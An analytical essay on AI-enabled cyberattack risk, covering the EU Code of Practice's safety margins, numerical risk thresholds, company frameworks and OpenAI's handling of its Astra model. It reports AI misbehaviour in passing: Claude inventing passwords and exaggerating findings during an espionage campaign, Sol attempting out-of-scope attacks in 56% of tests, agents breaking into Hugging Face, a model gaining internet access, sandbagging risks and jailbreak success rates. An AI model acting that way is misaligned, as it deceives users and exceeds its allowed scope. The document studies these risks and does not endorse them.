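The attacks of the past two years are a partial check on these estimates. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes an operation against about thirty organisations that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude for an estimated 80% to 90% of the work and stepped in at a few key decisions. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or exaggerated what it had found, which slowed the attackers down.

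This campaign counts against the finding that AI would slightly hinder state espionage. The language model's claim that AI tools create difficulties for skilled attackers was correct, but this group evidently thought the tools were worth using anyway. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the attackers were stealing information and had no reason to cause widespread damage.

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, which would mean about 1,400 exploited flaws, roughly twice as many as the year before. However, defenders can also fix a flaw once it is on record.

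In November, the NCSC found more AI-assisted attacks but no new weaknesses. This suggests that, of the four factors, the number of attackers or attempts has risen. It is not evidence that each successful attack does more damage, which would matter most for a catastrophe.

Tests give the clearest sign of a change in the most dangerous ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch AI could not tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws, which Halstead and Righetti's elite exploits also require. On the previous trend, the ability to exploit flaws would still have reached this level within a year, so the review supports shorter forecasts but does not suggest that progress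 has departed from that trend.

### What years without a catastrophe can prove

No cyberattack has yet caused $100 billion of damage, and *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its electricity grid as of March 2026. Statisticians can judge how reassuring such a record is with the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is below roughly 3 ÷ n, because an event with that probability would be absent from n trials in a row only about 5% of the time.

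Johansmeyer's list of cyber catastrophes starts in 1998 and contains none that cost more than $100 billion. Nearly thirty years without one puts the upper limit on the annual probability at about 10%. The record is therefore compatible with Henderson and colleagues' 0.5% a year, and with a risk twenty times higher.

The period that matters for AI is much shorter, about one year if we start counting from Anthropic's report in November 2025. With one year of data, the rule of three gives a useless upper limit of 300% on the annual probability. The exact calculation for a single trial gives 95%, so a year without a catastrophe barely narrows the range of possible probabilities.

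Counting attacks instead of years does not solve the problem. If 100,000 attempted attacks in a year cause no catastrophe, the upper limit on the risk is 3 in 100,000 per attempt, which still allows an average of up to three catastrophes from another 100,000 attempts the following year. Most of those attempts also could never have caused a catastrophe.

Years without a cyber catastrophe count against high estimates of its likelihood. Suppose one person puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm at 41% and another puts it at 5%. Five years without one would be about eleven times more likely if the second person were right. However, the experts' 41% applies only once AI that can write elite exploits is freely available, so the absence of such a worm in 2026 would not count against it. Even thirty years without one would provide little evidence for choosing between small probabilities, such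 as 1% and 0.01%.

Near misses provide some of the information that a count of catastrophes leaves out. WannaCry stopped spreading after seven hours because it happened to contain a kill switch, and Halstead and Righetti think modest changes to either WannaCry or NotPetya could have raised the damage to around $100 billion. If each worm had a 10% chance of causing that much damage, the expected number of $100 billion attacks between 2009 and 2025 was 0.2, or a little over 1% a year. The 10% is a guess, but treating both worms as evidence of safety assumes the chance was zero.

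## What the law requires: safety margins and severity limits

Since August 2025, companies that bring the most capable AI models to the European market have been legally required to assess and reduce risks like these, however uncertain the estimates are. The AI Act states this duty briefly, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives the detail. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a safety margin but doesn't specify how wide it should be. Laws in California and New York don't require a margin, but they set numerical thresholds for how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic.

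### Legal status and enforcement

The chapter covers models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

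Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. In July 2025, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Meta had refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic had voiced support. CSET described the main benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume that a company that follows the Code is following the law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes it the same way.

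This overstates the protection. Under Article 55(2) of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the presumption comes from following a harmonised European standard. Until such a standard exists, companies may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but the Code's list of objectives states that following it is not conclusive evidence. However, CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission issued an opinion in August 2025 that the Code meets the Act's requirements. A company that follows the Code therefore has a strong argument that it complies with the Act, but regulators can still disagree.

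The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have a further year, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

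The European Commission says on its AI Act help pages that it prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, in which its AI Office discusses a company's methods with the company. It reserves its formal powers for cases in which these dialogues are not enough. For now, the width of a safety margin is therefore more likely to come up in a private discussion than in a court case.

### From a list of risks to a decision

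A company that follows the chapter starts by identifying risks. It must always assess four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. This includes helping human attackers, whether by making such attacks possible for more people or by making them more damaging.

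The company then writes scenarios for each risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that tests AI models, suggests several for cyber offence. In one, an AI system finds several flaws as serious as those behind NotPetya, and someone packages them into a worm. In another, major cities lose power for more than a week. The template gives the damage as "$X billion" and leaves each company to fill in the figure.

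Next, the company tests the model. The testers must be at least as good as the attackers in the scenario at elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. The testers must also try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. The company uses the results and other evidence to estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

Under Measure 3.4, these estimates do not have to be numbers. The Code accepts a single word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high", or ranges for the probability and for the damage in euros. The choice matters a great deal for rare harms. If one analyst uses "unlikely" for a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack and another uses it for a 0.01% chance, their expected annual losses are $1 billion and $10 million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that companies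 have no specific guidance on how to present such estimates without hiding the uncertainty.

The company compares the results with its systemic risk tiers, the Code's term for capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do. METR's template has two tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the lower tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and the higher tier when it does the same with 40-hour challenges. At the lower tier, the company checks the identity of anyone who wants the model's advanced hacking abilities and monitors for misuse. At the higher tier, only thoroughly vetted users get those abilities, and usage limits prevent them from running a sustained campaign. METR stresses that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the safeguards may not be sufficient.

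The safety margin comes in when the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk and to allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

- the sources of risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the tests
- the assessments, for example if testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past
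- the safeguards, for example if attackers find a way around them

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company must therefore be able to explain why its safety margin is enough, not just show that it has one.

If the risk is not acceptable, or is likely to become unacceptable soon, the company must act before going ahead. It can add safeguards, limit who may use the model or keep it off the market, and it must then repeat the assessment. Under Measure 7.2, the company must also send the AI Office a detailed justification for going ahead, including details of its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to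 assess or reduce the risk. CSET criticises this limit.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a model solves 40% of a set of hacking exercises, and the company's tier begins at 60%. The company thinks its testers may have missed up to 15 points of ability through weak elicitation. It also expects that better tools and techniques could add up to 9 points before the next test.

40 + 15 + 9 = 64

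The total is above 60%, so the company treats the tier as reached, although the measured score is 20 points below that threshold. The company may still be able to release the model, but it must first put in place the safeguards it has set for that tier, such as identity checks, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The result depends on what the two allowances mean. Suppose each error would exceed its allowance only 5% of the time, and the errors are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero. The combined allowance is then √(15² + 9²), or 17.5 points. This brings the total to 57.5%, and the company would not treat the tier as reached.

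But these errors are unlikely to be centred on zero. Testers often miss an ability that a model has but seldom find one that it lacks, and techniques for using a model rarely get worse. Suppose the company expects to have missed 8 points and expects 6 points of progress, with worst cases 7 and 3 points higher respectively. It should add the expected amounts in full and combine only the uncertain parts, which gives 8 + 6 + √(7² + 3²), or 21.6 points. The total is then 61.6%, which just reaches the tier after all.

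A company can estimate the expected amounts from past assessments. If outside testers have scored its previous models 8 points higher on average than its own testers did, the company has a reason to add 8 points. The Code points towards this approach when it mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments.

Neither allowance covers the safeguards, which need their own margin. If the safeguards stopped 99 out of 100 harmful requests in testing, the company might assume that attackers will learn to get through five times as often, and then judge whether the risk is acceptable with 5 in 100 harmful requests succeeding.

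The company could also express its margin in time. If the hardest challenges a model can reliably solve double in length every six months, measured by the time an expert would need, a company whose best model can handle four-hour challenges is six months from METR's lower tier. Six months is also the longest normal interval between reports to the AI Office, so the company would have no time to spare.

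### Models treated as similarly safe

Appendix 2.2 also requires a safety margin when a company compares a new model with an earlier "safe reference model". The company can avoid some of the Code's duties, including the use of independent outside evaluators, if the new model is about as safe as the earlier one. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario, and it must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The margin must be "sufficiently wide" because the tests may be inaccurate and the company may lack information about the older model.

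Suppose the reference model scored 50% and the new one 49%, each with a standard error of 3 points. The standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, so if we have no other evidence, there is a 41% chance that the new model is more capable. To be 95% confident that the new model is not more capable, the company would need it to score about 7 points below the reference model.

A wide margin does not help if the reference model is dangerous. Any model released before the chapter appeared can serve as a reference without going through the Code's full assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company that never looked hard for such grounds could easily meet the second condition.

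### Precaution and proportionality

The Code opens with recitals, which are statements of principle that guide its interpretation. One recognises the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Under this recital, companies should take account of where current trends in adoption and research are heading when they identify risks. This widens the set of dangers a company must look for, but does not require the company to hold back a model whenever the evidence is incomplete.

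Another recital requires companies to put effort into assessing and reducing risks in proportion to those risks. This does not excuse them from studying improbable harms, since the Act defines risk by severity as well as probability. But a company has to study a risk to some extent before it can know how much study the risk deserves. If it relies on a first rough estimate that is too low, it may study a severe risk too little to discover the error. Applying a safety margin to the first estimate would reduce this problem.

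### A margin without a number

The main criticism of the Code's margin is that the Code specifies neither a number nor a method. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary, *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*, tells companies to "quantify" the margin, but the Code requires only details of it. METR's template offers example wording for most of the Code's requirements, but its August 2025 clause on margins only restates the three kinds of uncertainty. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues more broadly that no major framework for regulating AI has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms or explained how to verify that a company has stayed within it.

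In the worked example, a company that allowed a margin of only 10 points would put the same model at 50% and conclude it was safely below the tier. Both companies could call their margins appropriate. CSET accepts that companies choose how much risk they will tolerate, but argues that setting the tiers in advance prevents them from relaxing their standards just before a release. This is only partly true, because a company may revise its framework as long as it records the reasons and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

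Marta Ziosi, one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting of the chapter, and her colleagues found that developers often fail to include any safety margin when they apply their thresholds.

A defender of the Code can reply that any fixed number would be arbitrary or soon out of date. If evaluators replaced a test's exercises with harder ones, or if someone found a technique that doubled every model's score, a number written into the Code in 2025 would no longer mean what its drafters intended. The drafters expected change and asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

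This is a good argument against a single number for every company and test, but a weaker one against a common method for setting margins. The Commission could require each company to publish how far off its past assessments were, and to set a margin that would have covered 95% of those errors. The same rule would then give wider or narrower margins as the evidence changed. It would work poorly at first, because a company with ten past assessments can't estimate the worst 5% of errors well, and it would not protect against a mistake shared by every assessment. Even so, regulators could see why one company allowed 10 points and another 24.

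### Numerical risk thresholds

A more ambitious proposal is to limit the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a maximum yearly chance of a certain number of deaths. A regulator or company could use the threshold directly, by refusing to release a model whose estimated risk is above it, or indirectly, by working out which abilities would push the risk above the limit and setting capability thresholds there.

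Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for such limits. Capability thresholds for hacking and for biological weapons may unintentionally allow very different amounts of risk, whereas a limit on expected deaths or damage applies to both in the same units. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

Aviation and nuclear regulators have used numbers like these for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it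 until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Regulators have rarely derived these limits from a systematic weighing of costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most had reviewed and copied thresholds from other industries or countries. Some looked at risks that people already accept, such as driving, and US nuclear regulators compared their industry with coal power. The results vary enormously. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, one survey they cite found these yearly limits:

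| | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The two countries' standards for an acceptable risk differ by a factor of 100,000. Regulators in other industries have found limits useful even when they are somewhat arbitrary, which weakens the objection that a number for AI would be arbitrary. With a limit, every company in the industry at least knows what it has to show. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable.

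A limit for AI would also need a clear scope. US regulators used to limit the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards to 30 in a million, and later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined. The overall standard hardly changed, but someone who compared only the numbers might have thought it had become more than three times as lenient. The same issue arises if an AI limit applies to each company separately. If each of 15 companies could add a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion cyberattack, together they could add about 0.15%, nearly a third of the 0.5% that Henderson and colleagues estimated for events of roughly that size from all causes.

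The strongest argument against a strict limit is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to enforce it. Koessler and colleagues call this the main limitation of their proposal. They also worry that companies would have a reason to produce artificially low estimates. As one remedy, they suggest having separate assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single person can easily skew the overall estimate.

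Informed estimates of AI's effect on cyber risk can differ by a factor of ten, so a cautious regulator with a limit of one in 10,000 might add a safety margin and require an estimate below one in 100,000. At present, a company could hardly support such a low estimate, because the chance of a serious error in its analysis would be larger than the estimate itself. A strict rule might therefore block every capable model or reward the companies that made the most optimistic assumptions. Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, mainly by helping to set capability thresholds. That approach seems right until the estimates improve.

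### How severe a harm has to be

Rules for severe AI risks also have to specify which harms are severe enough to count. The Code sets no threshold in deaths or money, but it does rank harms through its deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

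California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does set numerical limits. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which it defines by the harm a single incident could cause. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a limit of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that bring it close to California's law, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI defines severe harm in its own frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The table uses the April 2025 version.

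| | Deaths or serious injuries | Financial loss | Attacks by an AI acting alone | Attacks by people with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Covered | Not covered |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Covered | Covered |
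| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Covered | Covered |

The last column matters most for cyber operations. California's definition includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a criminal group used a model to write the code for another NotPetya and then directed the attack itself, the attack would fall outside this part of the definition, even though the damage could be ten times the state's limit. The law treats weapons differently. If a model gives someone expert-level help with a biological weapon, that counts even though a person does the rest.

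The boundary will be hard to apply. In the espionage campaign Anthropic reported, Claude did most of the work, but people intervened at a few points. A court would have to decide whether those interventions were meaningful oversight. An AI-driven worm that chose its own targets after a person released it would probably count as acting alone. As attackers hand more of the work to AI, California's definition will cover more of what they do, but it leaves out the AI help that matters most while people are still in charge.

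The financial limits create other gaps. In the scenarios for a very large worm, most of the loss is lost business, and it is unclear how much of that would count as property damage or property loss under California's law. Because the limit applies to a single incident, a thousand separate attacks costing $10 million each would not reach it, although together they would cost as much as NotPetya.

OpenAI's definition covers attacks by people, but its financial limit is much higher. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, NotPetya would have had to be twenty times as costly to qualify. Even the most severe version of the Lloyd's worm scenario, at $193 billion, would fall just short. The higher limit matters less in practice because OpenAI's safeguards depend on what a model can do, not on a forecast of the damage. Its "High" threshold for cybersecurity includes models that automate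 whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model that reaches it would trigger stronger safeguards even if nobody could describe an attack that would cost $200 billion.

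## How AI companies act before a danger is confirmed

The law leaves AI companies to choose their own thresholds and margins, and they have to do so with incomplete evidence about a model. If they wait for proof of danger, an attack could happen first. Since 2023, companies have tried several ways of acting sooner, such as testing models well before they reach the dangerous level and giving defenders access to a new model before anyone else. The fullest public record of such a decision covers OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in August 2026.

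### Where companies draw the line on cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus on the two usual cyber thresholds, significant help for unskilled attackers and whole attacks without a human. But its members' definitions, as they stood in January 2026, differ a good deal:

| Company | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
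| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish, or exploit critical zero-day flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them |
| Microsoft, "High" | Help a person of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI, "High" | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws |
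| OpenAI, "Critical" | Find and exploit zero-day flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from one general instruction |

Amazon and Microsoft define the danger by whom the model helps, while Meta and OpenAI define it by what the model can do alone. A model that helped beginners well but failed when working alone could reach Microsoft's threshold but not Meta's. The Forum also notes that companies generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who could do the most harm. The Russian officers charged over NotPetya would fall into that group.

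### A buffer measured in computing power

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if the safeguards for a level were not ready.

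A model can gain abilities between one test and the next, so Anthropic (2023) set a safety margin. It measured this margin in "effective compute", roughly the computing power it would have taken to train a model without any improvement in training techniques. It aimed for its tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. It also promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

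Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the tests should give a warning at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model just before it reaches 100, gets no warning, and does not test again until just before 400. The second test gives the warning, and effective compute could still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous.

The time this leaves depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic's current policy uses a ninefold increase in effective compute as an example of a year of progress. At that rate, the full buffer lasts about ten months, and the last factor of 1.5 lasts about two months. If progress were twice as fast, with effective compute increasing 81-fold each year, both periods would halve.

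Nobody could check the buffer, because confirming that a test gives its warning at a sixth of the dangerous level requires knowing where the dangerous level is. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy dropped the sixfold figure for its safety buffer. It required testers to match the effort that attackers were likely to make, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would raise the model's abilities. Anthropic also had to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. This was more honest than keeping a figure that nobody could verify, but a company that cannot verify a sixfold buffer will also struggle to show that a model is sufficiently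 far from danger. Outsiders also lost a number they could hold the company to.

### Alarms below the threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses the same problem by setting an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level, meant to warn when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The margin therefore depends on expected progress. In the earlier worked example, the tier began at a score of 60% and the company expected up to 9 points of progress before its next test, so the alert would be set at 51%. If the company expected up to 15 points instead, it should lower the alert to 45%. Google DeepMind says it may adjust its alerts or test more often if faster progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate.

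A model can trigger an alert without being dangerous. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) said that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level, and that the company had sped up its work on safeguards.

After an alert, Google DeepMind judges how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model still seems far away, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense if the alert came too early, but it also lets the company move the threshold after a model has reached it, and the framework contains no numbers for outsiders to check. The April 2026 version added a lower set of "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harms. These cover weapons and misaligned AI, but not cyberattacks.

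### When a danger cannot be ruled out

Companies can also add safeguards unless the evidence shows that a model is below a capability threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, it explained that it had not determined whether the model had passed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released the model under ASL-3, with filters to block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft.

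Days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a version effective from 14 May 2025 excluded all sophisticated insiders, because Anthropic judged that misuse was more likely to come from users getting around the filters than from theft. That judgment may be right, but Anthropic applied the standard early and made it easier to meet in the same month.

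OpenAI took a similar approach to hacking. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) reports that its models' scores on hacking exercises rose from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. About two months later, in February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the EU's Code of Practice, gives this practice as its example of an appropriate safety margin. OpenAI also treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may later get more out of the model.

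This rule widens the margin when the evidence is poor. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold of 60 points. The model must score below about 55 if the tests have a standard error of 3 points, and below about 44 if the standard error is 10 points. A company with bad tests therefore has to add safeguards sooner, which gives it a reason to improve its tests.

However, neither company has said how confident it must be to rule out a capability, which leaves room for inconsistency. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as an extra precaution. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy. The GovAI researchers Williams and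 Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version removed the entry-level researcher threshold and kept only a higher one.

### The inability safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind for an AI model is the inability case, which holds that the model could not cause the harm even if someone removed all its safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability case for hacking. Analysts list the ways a model could contribute to a serious attack, choose test tasks that represent each one, and argue from the model's failures on those tasks that it lacks the ability.

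The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The list includes every important route to serious harm.
- A model that could help with the real attack would succeed at the test tasks.
- The testers get as much out of the model as an attacker would.
- The model is not deliberately underperforming.
- New tools or techniques will not raise its ability too far before the next test.

If an argument that a model is harmless depends on five independent assumptions, and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 77%. If one is false, the model may still be harmless, but the argument is no longer enough to show it.

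Faults in the tests can make a model look more or less capable than it is. The Frontier Model Forum points out that models may have seen the solutions to some exercises during training, and that practice networks usually have no defenders. Both faults overstate the model's abilities, which errs on the side of caution. If the testers miss a technique, they underestimate the model. Once a model gets nearly every exercise right, the test can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities.

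Google DeepMind relies heavily on this kind of argument, since it treats a model that has reached none of the company's capability levels as acceptable to release. When a model is plainly capable of the harm, as OpenAI's Astra was, a company has to argue instead that its safeguards will stop people from using the ability and stop the model from using it unprompted.

### The Astra case

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had come to this conclusion the night before. No earlier model had been rated above High. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and that government agencies and outside safety organisations would test the model.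 Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI was already tightening its security because AI agents it was testing had recently broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that incident.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

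OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring to cover all reinforcement learning and tests in which its most capable models used tools. For Astra, it monitored every use of tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems to investigate. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

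The large training run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because its training data might have included some of the answers, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day flaws in the process. In trials run by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

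OpenAI judged that its safeguards were now good enough for a restricted release. A small group of testers would get the advanced hacking abilities first, and a programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend them to more defenders. Other users would get a version that refuses more requests, and OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Accounts it considered higher-risk would face broader refusals. By December, a version named GPT-6.2 Astra was publicly available.

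### What the early decision bought

OpenAI confirmed the danger 25 days after saying it could not rule it out. If it had waited for confirmation before acting, people could have kept using a Critical model for those 25 days in research systems that did not meet the stricter rules. Work on the stronger safeguards would also have started later, so the model would have been released later or with less protection.

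The early decision of 7 August clearly led to the extra monitoring of Astra and the halt to Astra work that didn't meet the new rules. The two-week training pause that month might have happened anyway. OpenAI's post of 18 August gives both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, but *Path to Astra* links the pause to the incident.

Astra refuses harmful requests more reliably than Sol, but not reliably enough for refusals to be the only safeguard. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, 8.5% of harmful requests succeeded with Astra, compared with 41% with Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI relies on its filters and account monitoring to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

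OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack systems outside their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A hundred such tests without an attempt would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, by the rule of three.

The new security rules left some gaps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a further pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI had restarted the large training run about three weeks before.

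Astra turned out to be as capable as OpenAI feared, but one correct call is little evidence that the rule is a good one. A company that treats every model it is unsure about as dangerous will rarely miss a dangerous one, so we would also need to know how often the rule delays a model that turns out to be harmless.

### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. A programme called Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model instead.

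Under staged access, a company releases a model to selected users first and widens access as evidence comes in. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this, giving the example of vetted cancer researchers who need potentially dangerous biological knowledge.

The defenders had a head start of about two months, and its value depended on how quickly they could use it. In the older data that Halstead and Righetti cite, it took around 100 days for half of users to install a patch. At a steady rate, about a third would be protected two months after its release. Many flaws had not been patched at all. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers.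 By that count, only about 4% had been fixed. A longer head start would help only if maintainers could keep up, and Anthropic could not have extended it indefinitely, because other companies' models were improving too.

### An earlier deadline for new cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms and says there is no immediate threat to the public. Both companies still brought forward their own switch to the newer US post-quantum standards, to the first half of 2027. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect these standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

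Here the margin is time. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows how it works for secret messages. If X is how many years a message must stay secret, Y is how long the switch will take, and Z is how long it will be before attackers can break the old system, there is a problem whenever

X + Y > Z

Suppose messages must stay secret for five years, switching to a new encryption system takes two, and attackers will be able to break the old system in six. A message sent just before the switch is finished has to stay secret until year seven, but anyone who kept a copy can read it in year six. Finishing the switch a year sooner removes the gap.

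The companies had enough reason to act without knowing Z, because it might be shorter than their plans had assumed and nobody can take back a message that an attacker has already copied. Hurrying is also risky, because experts have had less time to look for weaknesses in newer algorithms. An organisation can reduce that risk by using an old and a new algorithm together, so that an attacker has to break both.

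### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

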